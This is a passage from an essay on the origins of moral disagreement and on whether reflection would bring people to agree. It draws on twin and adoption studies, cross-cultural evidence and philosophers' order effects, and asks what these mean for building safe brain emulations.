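An earlier study by Kandler's group shows how much the simple formulas can mislead. After correction for measurement error, identical twins correlated at 0.88 on authoritarianism and fraternal twins at 0.60, which gives 56 percent for genes and 32 percent for the shared environment. On social dominance the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which gives 8 percent for genes and 58 percent for the shared environment. These estimates make the two attitudes seem to have entirely different origins, but they don't account for the resemblance between the twins' mothers and fathers, who correlated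 with each other at 0.45 and 0.42. When the researchers allowed for this, their estimates of the shared environment fell. Most of what remained seemed to come from influences within the twins' own generation, such as common friends, and not from their parents.

In the 2025 study, Kandler and colleagues analysed answers from 5,089 members of 1,440 German twin families. This time, genes contributed about equally to authoritarianism and social dominance. Parents also passed on authoritarianism through upbringing, but had no detectable influence of that kind on social dominance. The researchers had expected genes to matter more at 27 than at 15, because adults choose more of their own surroundings, but they found no reliable change. With age, authoritarianism depended more on surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings.

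Adoption offers a more direct test of upbringing, because adoptive parents raise a child without passing on any genes. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby et al., 2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. It measured seven attitudes: political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism (as listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science*). For most of these, it found that both parents influenced their children through genes and by other means. Genes had the largest effect on religiousness and social liberalism, and the home had the largest effect on political orientation and egalitarianism.

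This is good evidence that upbringing can have a lasting effect, since the adopted children had been adults for more than a decade. It may understate the effect, because agencies screen adoptive parents, so adoptive homes probably vary less than homes in general.

The effect of upbringing can depend on a person's genes. In Sweden, adopted children were more likely to vote as adults if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. But *Prebirth factors, postbirth factors, and voting* reports that the adoptive home made more difference to children whose biological mothers did not vote. Voting is a habit rather than a moral view, but moral views might develop in the same way.

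### Moral foundations and moral dilemmas

A person's politics depends on more than moral values, so some researchers have given twins questionnaires about morality itself. Many use moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. According to the theory, people everywhere base their morality on a few innate concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, but differ in how much weight they give each.

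Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) tested the theory on Australian twins and found that the foundations were neither heritable nor stable over time. Haidt replied on his website, The Righteous Mind, that the first of their two surveys had used an improvised questionnaire so short that it measured almost nothing. A poor questionnaire can make a trait look less heritable than it is. If half the variation in people's answers is measurement error, a trait that is 50 percent heritable will look 25 percent heritable.

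Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, then reanalysed the data in ways deliberately favourable to Haidt. For instance, they dropped every question on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical ones. Estimated heritability was still only 12 to 14 percent on the shorter questionnaire and 23 to 24 percent on the longer one. Models with no genetic influence fitted the answers just as well, so these data could not distinguish a modest genetic effect from none. Zakharin and Bates (2023) later reported strong heritability in two samples of twins. Their method focuses on what answers to related questions have in common, which removes much of the noise. Their result makes Haidt's complaint about measurement more plausible, though the size of the genetic effect remains unsettled.

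Results for moral dilemmas are less mixed. Smith and Hatemi found consistent signs of heritability when they asked twins about dilemmas instead. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which Timothy Bates gave a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes to 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Impartial concern for everyone's welfare was 58 percent heritable, and willingness to harm some people for a greater good was 42 percent heritable. Growing up in the same household made hardly any difference.

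Bates also found largely different genetic influences on the two attitudes. A person may inherit a strong tendency to care about strangers without any tendency to accept harming one person to save five. The example of Ann and Ben depends on this kind of variation. A preprint summarised in Health & Medicine Week (2024) divided morality into seven types, concerned with matters such as family, fairness and property, and also found several separate heritable influences on them.

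### Identical twins who disagree

Identical twins share nearly all of their brain architecture and tuning. If these determined a person's moral outlook, the twins would disagree on moral questions only where one of them had made a mistake.

Identical twins don't always share the same views. Kandler and colleagues estimate, after correcting for measurement error, that influences identical twins do not share account for 14 percent of the differences in authoritarianism and 37 percent of those in social dominance. This implies correlations between identical twins of 0.86 and 0.63. By the formula that converted Ann and Ben's correlation into a rate of agreement, identical twins would fall on the same side of the average 83 percent of the time for authoritarianism and 72 percent of the time for social dominance, compared with 50 percent for two strangers.

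The corrected figures probably leave out some disagreement about particular cases, because the correction keeps only what a person's answers to several questions have in common. Two sisters might have the same general liking for order and still disagree about whether a clinic may discard an embryo.

Experience may not cause all of these differences. Chance affects how each brain grows, even before birth, so identical genes don't build perfectly identical brains, and some differences between identical twins may be inborn without being genetic. Chance also helped to make the bracket-sorting networks diverge. Nobody has tested whether identical twins who disagree would still disagree after long reflection, so a defender of the shared-brain view can dismiss their differences as accidents that more thought would remove.

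Twins can also help show whether a particular experience changes people's views. People with more schooling tend to score lower on authoritarianism, but the cause might be their genes or family background. In *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that compares twins with different amounts of education. According to Petrova (2026), in *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs*, part of the link may come directly from schooling, but most of it does not. Attributing the whole difference between graduates and everyone else to university therefore overstates its effect.

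### What a small family effect means

The home environment that siblings share made almost no difference to the utilitarian attitudes that Bates measured. It seems to matter more for authoritarianism and general political orientation, though less than most parents would probably guess. People who use the argument from disagreement often assume that upbringing produces the differences in moral views. If they were right, unrelated children raised in one home would agree much more than strangers do, and twin studies would show a large effect of shared environment.

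"Shared environment" is narrower than "upbringing" because it covers only influences that make siblings alike. A strict father might make one daughter obedient and another rebellious. A twin study would count this effect as part of the remainder left after genes and shared environment, even though his strictness shaped both daughters. Parents can also influence children in ways that depend on the children's genes, as Swedish parents seem to have done with voting.

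A twin study also can't detect the effect of something every family in the sample does. If all parents in a country teach their children that cousins must not marry, the lesson may strongly influence people's moral views, but it doesn't explain why any two people in the country differ.

The simple formulas can also err in the opposite direction. Devout parents may pass on genes that incline a child to religion and also take the child to church every week. Kandler and colleagues found a similar link between genes and upbringing for authoritarianism. The formulas count the resulting resemblance as shared environment, even though part of it would disappear if the parents raised a child without their genes.

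### Differences in the brain

If people's tuning differs, some of the differences may be visible in the brain. *Political Orientations Are Correlated with Brain Structure in Young Adults* (2011) compared British people's brain scans with how they placed themselves on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Conservatives tended to have more grey matter in the amygdala, which helps to process fear and other emotions. Liberals tended to have more in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in making decisions.

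Early findings of this sort often fail to replicate in larger samples. Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte (2024), in *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, tried to reproduce this one with scans of 928 Dutch people and several measures of ideology. They found the link with the amygdala again, but it was small, and they found no consistent link with the anterior cingulate. They also searched the whole brain for links in half of their sample, registered the results as predictions, and tested them on the other half. This gave one more weak link, between conservatism and the right fusiform gyrus, an area that helps people recognise faces.

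*The Amygdala and Politics* reports that a study in Singapore also linked right-wing attitudes to a larger amygdala. The link is probably real, because similar results have come from three countries with very different politics. But it is too weak to reveal much about any one person's opinions, and nobody knows what causes it. A difference in the brain might make someone worry about crime, but years of worrying might just as easily change the brain. The finding is consistent with people sharing a brain architecture, since conservatives and liberals all have an amygdala and differ slightly in its size.

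### Why heritability says little about culture

Culture can matter a great deal even if moral views are highly heritable, because heritability concerns only the differences within one population. The University of Gothenburg's *Twin method* gives the example of walking on two legs. Genes determine that humans walk this way, yet the trait's heritability is close to zero, because almost everyone does it and those who can't have usually had an accident. Likewise, the genes that build everyone's brain to the same plan can't explain why people's moral views differ.

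Twin studies can miss the effect of culture in the same way. Suppose that people in two countries rate, from 0 to 100, how much the state should do for the poor. Within each country, the standard deviation is 10 and heritability is 50 percent. The average is 40 in one country and 60 in the other, entirely because of their histories. A twin study in either country would find that genes account for half the variation there, but it would not detect the 20-point gap because all the twins in the study grew up in the same country.

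If researchers instead pooled equal numbers of twins from both countries, the total variance would be 100 within the countries plus 100 between them. Genes would account for 50 of the 200, so heritability would fall to 25 percent, although nobody's genes or opinions had changed. The gap between the countries would now count as shared environment.

Genes and culture can also act together. Willoughby and colleagues found that religiousness was among the most heritable of the attitudes they studied. Highly religious Americans are much more likely than others to object to editing babies' genes, so genes may well influence Americans' views of embryo editing through religiousness. But the same inborn tendency could lead to a different view in another culture. In the late 1980s, a devout Catholic would have learned that IVF was wrong even for a married couple, while a devout Sunni Muslim would have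 learned that a married couple could use it.

### Germany after reunification

The division of Germany was close to an experiment on culture, because a population that had shared one country was divided between two economic systems from 1945 to 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, compared the two groups after reunification and found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

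An earlier version of the work, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), reported that East Germans also wanted more redistribution (taxes and benefits that move money from rich to poor) than West Germans did. The gap remained even after accounting for poorer people's greater gain from redistribution. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* explains that schools might have created this preference by teaching the virtues of communism, or people might simply have become used to a large state.

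Many East Germans fled to the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who disliked the system most were probably the most likely to leave. That could explain part of the gap, but it doesn't as easily explain why the gap was larger among people who had lived under communism for longer.

In 2005, economists calculated that East and West Germans would need one to two generations to reach the same views on redistribution. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* found that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that the gap was closing more and more slowly. Even East and West Germans born after reunification differed, which suggests that parents had passed on views formed in East Germany. A twin study confined to the East would miss much of this parental influence, because so many eastern parents passed on similar views.

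Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal (2011) used surveys from across Europe to compare immigrants with people in the countries they had left. Immigrants from countries where people strongly favour redistribution tended to favour it too, and so did their children born in the new country. The parents might have been unusual before they moved, but the children grew up under the new country's institutions, and their answers still reflected their families' old culture.

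### How children learn local rules

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, concludes that young children tend to start out markedly selfish and later learn to share and help through contact with social norms, which vary greatly from place to place. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) notes that cultural differences are already clear by middle childhood in games where players can keep money or other rewards or give some away.

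Bailey House and colleagues (2020) studied generosity in eight very different societies. Adults' generosity depended on what people in their society considered right. Children in all eight became more responsive to new norms in a similar way as they grew, and it was also in middle childhood that their behavior began to differ between societies. So children came to behave differently across societies through a similar way of learning norms.

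*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) describes a broad consensus that every culture has norms but that their content varies widely. Most societies forbid killing and encourage sharing, for example, but they differ widely in how much harm they tolerate, especially against women and outsiders. All humans can pick up the rules of the people around them, but those rules differ from place to place. In this respect people are a little like the "something maximizer", the imaginary device that copies whatever object it is given.

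But what children learn may not be permanent. The 2025 study found that children who entered an unfamiliar social setting adjusted their behaviour to its norms after only brief exposure. It also cites research on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who often move between camps. Camps continued to differ in how much their members contributed to a common pool in a game, which suggests that people adapt to whichever camp they join. However, people can give more in a game without changing their minds about what is right, just as an adult can follow the rules of a new workplace for years while privately disagreeing with them.

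### New technologies

Almost all of this evidence concerns familiar matters such as authority, redistribution, religion and sharing. Nobody seems to have published a twin or adoption study of attitudes to embryo editing, brain implants or mind uploading. Martin and colleagues (1986) perhaps came closest when they asked twins about computerised music and found that attitudes to it were partly heritable. Computerised music was fairly new at the time, but it raised no great moral question.

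There is some indirect evidence that genes matter. People who find it acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several also tend to approve of mind uploading, and willingness to harm for a greater good was 42 percent heritable in Bates's study. This is only suggestive, because two attitudes can both be partly heritable and still be correlated for non-genetic reasons. Comparisons between countries are scarce. Americans and Chinese people made similar choices between embryos, while religion predicted disapproval of uploading in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. Neither comparison separates culture from other differences between the samples.

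A twin study could fill much of this gap by asking the same pairs about both familiar and new cases. If genes largely determine how much weight people give to different considerations, identical twins should agree much more than fraternal twins on both kinds of case. If how people extend their values depends on chance or on experiences that twins don't share, much of that extra agreement should disappear on the new cases. The researchers would need to ask every question twice, because people may answer unfamiliar questions less consistently, which would make identical twins look more different than they are.

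## Whether reflection would bring people to agree

Genes, upbringing, culture and chance help to explain why people hold different moral views now, but two people who start with different views could still reach the same conclusion through reflection. According to Premise 4, idealized reflection would not always lead to agreement.

Whether reflection would bring people to agree matters a lot to anyone who hopes to build a safe emulation. An emulation might run faster than a brain, so it could have years to consider a question before anyone needed the answer. If reflection led everyone to the same conclusions, it would hardly matter whose brain the team had scanned, and polls about embryo editing would only show how much thinking people still had to do. If people would still disagree after reflection, the choice of person would matter just as much however long the emulation had to think.

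### Reasons to expect agreement

Many moral disputes involve mistakes that reflection should remove. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. *Bounded Morality* (2026) adds that people who share the same values can still disagree, because nobody has time to think everything through. One person may consider more of those affected by a decision, while another follows its consequences further ahead. With unlimited time, each could do both.

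Moorhouse and MacAskill also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that philosophy progresses slowly because the human cortex is badly suited to it. Bostrom compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, today's disagreements are weak evidence of what better thinkers would conclude. But an emulation would copy a human brain, so running it faster would give it more time to think without improving its cortex.

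Moral realism offers another reason to expect agreement. Mathematicians in different countries agree on theorems because there are facts about which theorems are true, and if there are also moral truths, moral thinkers might come to agree in the same way. Most philosophers lean towards realism. But human reflection might never find some moral truths, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who learned moral truths might not act on them. If believing that something is wrong always motivates a person, people may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices, just as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, everyone could agree on what is wrong without changing how they act.

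People might also converge by deferring to one another. Suppose two equally careful and well-informed people are 70 percent and 30 percent confident that uploading kills the patient, and each knows that the other is just as likely to be right. If each moves a tenth of the way towards the other's view whenever they meet, the gap shrinks by a fifth each time and falls from 40 percentage points to about 4 after ten meetings.

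This makes sense when there is a fact to get right, but less sense when the question is what each of them values, because Ben's love of wild rivers is not evidence that Ann loves them too. Even where evidence is relevant, most philosophers think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 70 percent held this view and 19 percent rejected it.

In an online debate about what humanity should aim for, one commenter applied the argument from error to religion, doubting that a Catholic and a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure would still disagree after enough reflection, however different their ideal worlds look now. The commenter argued that Catholicism is false and that people can keep believing it only by avoiding certain simple, true thoughts.

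A Catholic could make the same argument about atheism equally well, since whoever is wrong about God would discover the mistake. But correcting a belief may not change the values it helped form. A former Catholic who no longer thinks embryos have souls may still feel that a clinic should not throw embryos away, and may see no reason to give up that feeling.

The same commenter expected people to agree a lot about whether slavery is wrong and less about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, where they can make different choices. People disagree about embryo editing far more than about slavery, but they can't treat it as a matter of taste, because the parents' choice affects a child who had no say.

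### What present agreement rests on

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring most people to the same values. Their standard is demanding, since it requires most people with power to come to hold the correct moral view and also act on it. They argue that people's current agreement that health, wealth and freedom are good doesn't show that humanity is close to meeting this standard, because these goods are useful for almost any goal and people with very different ultimate goals can all want them.

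Some people think a good life has as much pleasure as possible, while others think it is one in which a person's preferences are satisfied. Both groups want to cure diseases. Once technology has done that, the first group might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. The second group would see this as a disaster. The train lines in Alexander's map of morality share a route for so long partly because nearly every destination requires health and money. The lines separate only when people have enough of both.

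People also have practical reasons to agree with those around them. Someone with very unusual moral views risks losing friends and business, and a group with such views may face force. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure in the late nineteenth century. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation that Mormons should give up the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Pressure changed what people believed as well as what they did, so it can produce real agreement, but on whatever the stronger side favours. An emulation that spent a century of its own time thinking alone would escape much of this pressure, and might drift away from views that its original held partly to fit in.

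Moral progress may not be strong evidence for convergence. Over the past few centuries many societies have rejected slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy, or at least claimed to, but Moorhouse and MacAskill offer several explanations that give no reason to expect the trend to continue. Liberal values may have spread because of which countries industrialised first and which won the major wars. They may suit industrial economies, or countries may have adopted them to make trade and peace easier.

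None of these explanations rules out that people also learned something. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much of the progress happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. This is an especially serious problem for new cases, because chickens and people who do not exist yet cannot do these things. Someone could also design a digital mind that never complains, however badly its owners treat it.

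### Ten metres and a hundred miles

People may also agree now because they have barely started to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot will still be near each other after 10 metres, whichever way they go. But if their directions differ by just 5 degrees, they will be almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also picture reflection as a partly random walk. Suppose moral views lie along a line and two people start at the same point. Each step of reflection moves each person one unit to the left or right at random. After *n* steps, their typical distance apart (the square root of the average squared distance) is √(2*n*). This distance keeps growing, though more slowly than if they moved steadily in opposite directions.

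This assumes that nothing pulls their views together. Suppose instead that before every step, each person moves 1 percent of the way back towards the same fixed point, which might be a moral truth or a set of human feelings that no argument can suppress for long. The typical distance between them then levels off at √(2/(1 − 0.99²)), or about 10. If their fixed points are instead 100 units apart, perhaps because one person is naturally more fearful, they end up about 100 units apart.

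| Steps of reflection | Distance with no pull | Distance with a shared pull | Distance with separate pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 9 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 10 | 101 |

Long reflection therefore need not end in disagreement, because even a weak pull towards shared values keeps people together however long they reflect. The pull need not come from a moral truth, so someone who rejects moral realism can still expect humans to converge. Comparing reflection to a walk doesn't show whether such a pull exists, so Moorhouse and MacAskill need a separate argument that it doesn't.

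### Questions that no theory settles

Their argument concerns what they call free parameters, the choices that a moral outlook leaves open. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. People who don't accept utilitarianism would also have to agree on what else matters, how to trade one good against another, and whether twice as much of a good thing is twice as good.

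Suppose there are 20 such choices, and two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each. If the choices are independent, the chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. But the choices are probably connected, since someone who likes a simple answer to one question may like simple answers to others, which would raise the chance of complete agreement.

If moral realism is true, correct answers might exist for people to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore direct this argument mainly at subjectivists, who think that what is right depends on a person's own attitudes. A subjectivist can say that the right action is the one she would prefer after ideal reflection, but reflection involves choices. She has to decide how to resolve conflicts between her preferences, how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition, which arguments should persuade her,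 and how far from her present views she is willing to go. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would find their idealized selves alien and ignore them, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

An objectively correct way to reflect would settle these choices, but people mostly become subjectivists because they doubt that such a way exists. If each person reflects in the way they currently prefer, they have little reason to expect that they will all reach the same result.

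This is a good argument against complete agreement, but it is less clear how much it matters for a safe emulation, because Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking what it would take to achieve nearly the best possible future. They accept a version of the fragility of value. Two emulations that disagreed about which pleasures are best might still both refuse to deceive the people who made them. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise and trade between people with different values than in universal agreement.

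### Extending a concept is also a practice

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* examines how people extend a concept from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Philosophers often compare their intuitions about particular cases with general principles and adjust both until they fit. There can be more than one good fit, so careful philosophers may start from the same intuitions and end with different principles.

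Carlsmith's example is whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. Two people with the same values might disagree about this. Suppose both hate cruelty and want new medicines. One looks for a principle that treats like cases alike, cannot find one that protects newborn babies but not pigs, and concludes that the experiments are wrong. The other asks which accepted practice the experiments most resemble, decides that it is farming, and allows them. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend moral concepts to a case like this, although people may still care a great deal about which way others choose.

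*E*, the outcome of a person's idealized reflection, depends on *V*, the values they start with, and on *M*, their method of extending them. Two people with the same *V* can therefore reach different *E* if they differ in *M*. In practice, it is hard to separate the effects of *V* and *M*. If two philosophers disagree about whether an emotional speech manipulates its audience, they may have begun with different concepts of manipulation, or they may have refined the same concept in different ways.

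Carlsmith mainly wants to know how to make AI systems extend human concepts in ways that humans would endorse. At least in ethics, the right method may depend on accidents of human psychology, so an intelligent alien would not necessarily share it. Carlsmith mentions brain emulation as one possible source of thinking that is human enough for the most delicate questions. This is probably the best reason to hope that emulations would be safe, since they would at least extend concepts by a human method, even if other things went wrong.

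Carlsmith says that different humans may extend their values by different methods, even on reflection. He does not measure how much they differ. The experiment with the Martian organism is slight evidence that they do differ, since volunteers extended the same lessons by different methods.

Many such differences are harmless. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and disagreeing about whether a hot dog is a sandwich does no harm. Carlsmith worries more about manipulation. A very capable AI would constantly have to choose how to influence people, in situations that no human has faced. Often it could not ask them what they considered acceptable, because the way it phrased the question could determine their answer.

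### The same arguments in two orders

One person using a single method might also reach different conclusions depending on which argument came first. Suppose Marta, the nurse, wonders whether deleting a paused emulation would be wrong. Her view can range from −10 (deleting it is harmless) to +10 (deleting it is as bad as murder), and she starts at 0.

One argument compares a paused mind to a patient under deep anaesthesia. The patient feels nothing, yet killing him would be murder, so deleting a paused mind is nearly as bad. The other argument compares a paused mind to a frozen embryo, which also feels nothing. Marta thinks a clinic may discard the embryo, so deleting a paused mind is nearly harmless. The first argument points to +8 and the second to −8.

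Suppose Marta takes an argument seriously only if its conclusion is within 10 points of her present view, and then moves halfway towards it. If she hears about the patient first, she moves to +4. The embryo argument is now 12 points away, so she looks for a flaw and rejects it because an embryo has never been awake. If she hears about the embryo first, she moves to −4 and then rejects the patient argument because the patient still has a living body. Each time she hears both arguments again, she moves closer to +8 in the first case and closer to −8 in the second.

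Both differences Marta noticed are real, so she has not obviously made a mistake in either case. She started from the same view both times, which makes this an example of path dependence.

Now suppose she never rejects an argument and always moves halfway. After many repetitions, it no longer matters which argument she heard first, but her view keeps switching between about +2.7, when she has just heard about the patient, and about −2.7, when she has just heard about the embryo.

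A defender of convergence might say that ideal reflection would not depend on hearing the arguments in one particular order. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. Marta would then learn that the order mattered, but she would still need some way to choose between her two conclusions.

### How the order of cases affects philosophers

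Experiments show that the order in which people consider moral cases can affect their judgements, at least for a few minutes. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Cushman gave people pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person instead. In the Push case, the bystander stops it by pushing a heavy person into its path.

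Schwitzgebel (2011) lists the share of people in each group who rated the two actions as equally good or bad.

| Group | Saw Switch first | Saw Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People's opinion of pushing is fairly stable, but their opinion of switching tends to drop to the same level if they have just considered pushing. So someone who sees Push first often condemns both, while someone who sees Switch first is more likely to judge the two differently.

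The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. Later in the questionnaire, they considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. According to Schwitzgebel (2015), 62 percent of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. This looks like path dependence, because a person who accepts the principle might then apply it to other cases.

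Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the rest.

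The extra thought changed their judgements. Of those who had to reflect, 39 percent rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54 percent of the others. But the order of the cases made about as much difference in both groups. Specialists in ethics were no less sensitive to order, with 26 percent rating the cases equally when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second.

Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a programme that would save some people for certain and one that might save everybody or nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent preferred the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but only 32 percent did when the same options described how many would be saved.

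However, the effect on principles did not reappear. This time, 59 percent of philosophers accepted double effect after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing the other case first. The effect on judgements of particular cases is more reliable. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies confirmed it.

The philosopher Regina Rini finds these results puzzling. If someone asked Peter Singer, who has written about poverty for decades, whether people ought to give to the poor, he would remember the answer he always gives rather than work out a new one, so the order of the questions would make no difference. Rini suggests that the philosophers whose answers changed with the order may have had no settled view of trolley cases. But in the 2015 study, those who said they already had a stable opinion were swayed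 just as easily.

Two other critics, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, doubt that seeing a pair of cases has any lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs. Schwitzgebel agrees, and concludes that philosophers' opinions shift in different directions on different occasions. Philosophers are therefore like the second version of Marta, who keeps changing her mind, rather than the first, who settles on a permanent conclusion. Years of reflection might average out this instability.

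The 2020 PhilPapers survey found the same effect. Among philosophers who would not push the man off the footbridge, 67 percent would turn the trolley when asked about the footbridge first, and 84 percent when asked about it second. But the survey also tested nine other pairs of related questions, including one on personal identity and the teletransporter, and found no clear order effect in any of them. Judgments about trolley cases may be unusually easy to influence, so they are a weak basis for general claims about how people reflect.

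### Eleven years of philosophers' opinions

The 2020 survey repeated 30 questions from 2009, and some philosophers answered both times, with 11 years in between to read, teach and argue. The table shows how their answers changed. As before, the chance of disagreement is the chance that two people picked at random from those who chose one of the two answers chose different ones.

| Question | 2009 | 2020 | Chance that two disagree, 2009 | Chance that two disagree, 2020 |
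|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley towards one person to save five? | Yes 75%, no 6% | Yes 67%, no 11% | 14% | 24% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 55%, no 31% | Yes 56%, no 28% | 46% | 44% |
| Would you survive the teletransporter? | Yes 40%, no 33% | Yes 36%, no 34% | 50% | 50% |
| Does God exist? | Yes 10%, no 79% | Yes 11%, no 77% | 20% | 21% |

On most questions the balance of opinion moved by less than 2 percentage points. The largest change was on the trolley problem, where opinion became more divided. Support for consequentialism, the family of theories in which an action's results determine whether it is right, fell from 29 to 24 percent, while support for virtue ethics rose from 16 to 19 percent. If something does draw people towards a shared view, its effect was too weak to notice over these 11 years.

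The totals understate how many philosophers changed their minds, because one who gave up realism could cancel out one who adopted it. They also don't show what would have happened if everyone had read the same books and tried hard to find mistakes in their own views. Professional philosophers have some reason not to look for such mistakes, since many have built careers on defending a position.

The figures on God bear on the claim that Catholicism would not survive reflection. The philosophers who answered twice did not become less religious. Among those who chose either theism or atheism in 2020, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. The specialists have presumably thought about God more than their colleagues, but many of them probably chose the field because they already believed, so the gap is not evidence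 that reflection leads to religion. It does suggest that a person can know the usual objections very well and still believe.

### What a few days of discussion can show

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, often over a weekend, and then survey them again. A citizens' jury is smaller and usually ends with a joint recommendation. Such juries have considered genome editing. Both methods come closer to idealized reflection than an ordinary poll does, because participants learn facts and have to answer objections.

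A weekend of reflection does not give anyone better reasoning abilities or decades to reconsider a principle. The walking model suggests that a short period can also reveal little about whether a shared pull is keeping people's views close. After 100 steps, two people with no pull on their views are typically 14 units apart and two with a shared pull are 9 apart, a difference that a small study could easily miss. After 10,000 steps, the distances are 141 and 10.

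Agreement within a jury can also be misleading. Members who must write a joint recommendation have a reason to agree even if their values stay different, and a confident speaker may win over the rest. Comparing separate juries would reveal more than watching one. Suppose ten juries receive the same information about embryo editing, and half the members of each are in favour at the start. If all ten end with about 70 percent in favour, something is pulling people the same way, perhaps the facts or their shared psychology. If five juries end near 90 percent and five near 20 percent, most members will have come to agree with the rest of their jury, but their conclusion will have depended on which jury they were in. Slanted information could also produce the first result, so the organisers would need to vary who wrote it.

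## How far a shared brain narrows the range of moral views

Of ten citizens' juries, five might favour embryo editing and five oppose it, but it is hard to imagine any jury recommending that clinics edit embryos to make children suffer. A defender of the shared-brain view can accept all four premises of the argument from disagreement and still make this point. Perhaps brain architecture rules out nearly all the answers that some possible mind could give to a new moral question, but leaves more than one.

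### Sufficient and necessary

Brain architecture is sufficient for a person's values if it determines them by itself, and necessary if no mind could have such values without it. The argument from disagreement is only about whether architecture is sufficient.

Moral disagreement among humans cannot show that human brain architecture is unnecessary for human-like values, because everyone who disagrees has that architecture. Similarly, comparing houses that burned down with houses that did not might identify wiring or candles as a cause, but it would not reveal that fire needs oxygen, because all the houses contained it. To find out whether the architecture is necessary, researchers would have to study minds that work differently.

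Let *R* be the set of all the values that people with ordinary brains could reach through idealized reflection. The argument from disagreement shows that *R* has at least two members. The defender claims that *R* is a tiny part of all the values a mind could have. This claim doesn't require human brain architecture to be necessary for reaching *R*. A machine of some other design might also end up there, perhaps by learning from people.

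How often people disagree is a poor measure of how much their shared brain architecture excludes. Suppose a new moral question has a million possible answers and architecture rules out all but a thousand. If people choose among the thousand at random, two of them will agree only once in a thousand times, even though architecture has excluded 99.9 percent of the answers. They would agree just as rarely if there had been only a thousand possible answers and architecture had excluded none. It is better to look for narrowing in moral patterns that turn up everywhere.

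### Self-driving cars and runaway trolleys

In 2016, researchers launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail, for example three elderly people crossing the street or two adults and a child in the car. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that about 2.3 million people took part. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed their 40 million decisions.

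Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* reports that the strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength. For example, people in a group of countries that included many in Asia favoured the young less. *The Moral Machine experiment* reports that such differences correlate with countries' institutions and cultural traditions.

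Hardly anyone grew up with a rule about how to program a self-driving car, so agreement about it is some evidence that people agree on new cases. But the underlying question, whether to save one person or five, is old. Whether a copy of a mind is a person is much less like anything people have faced before.

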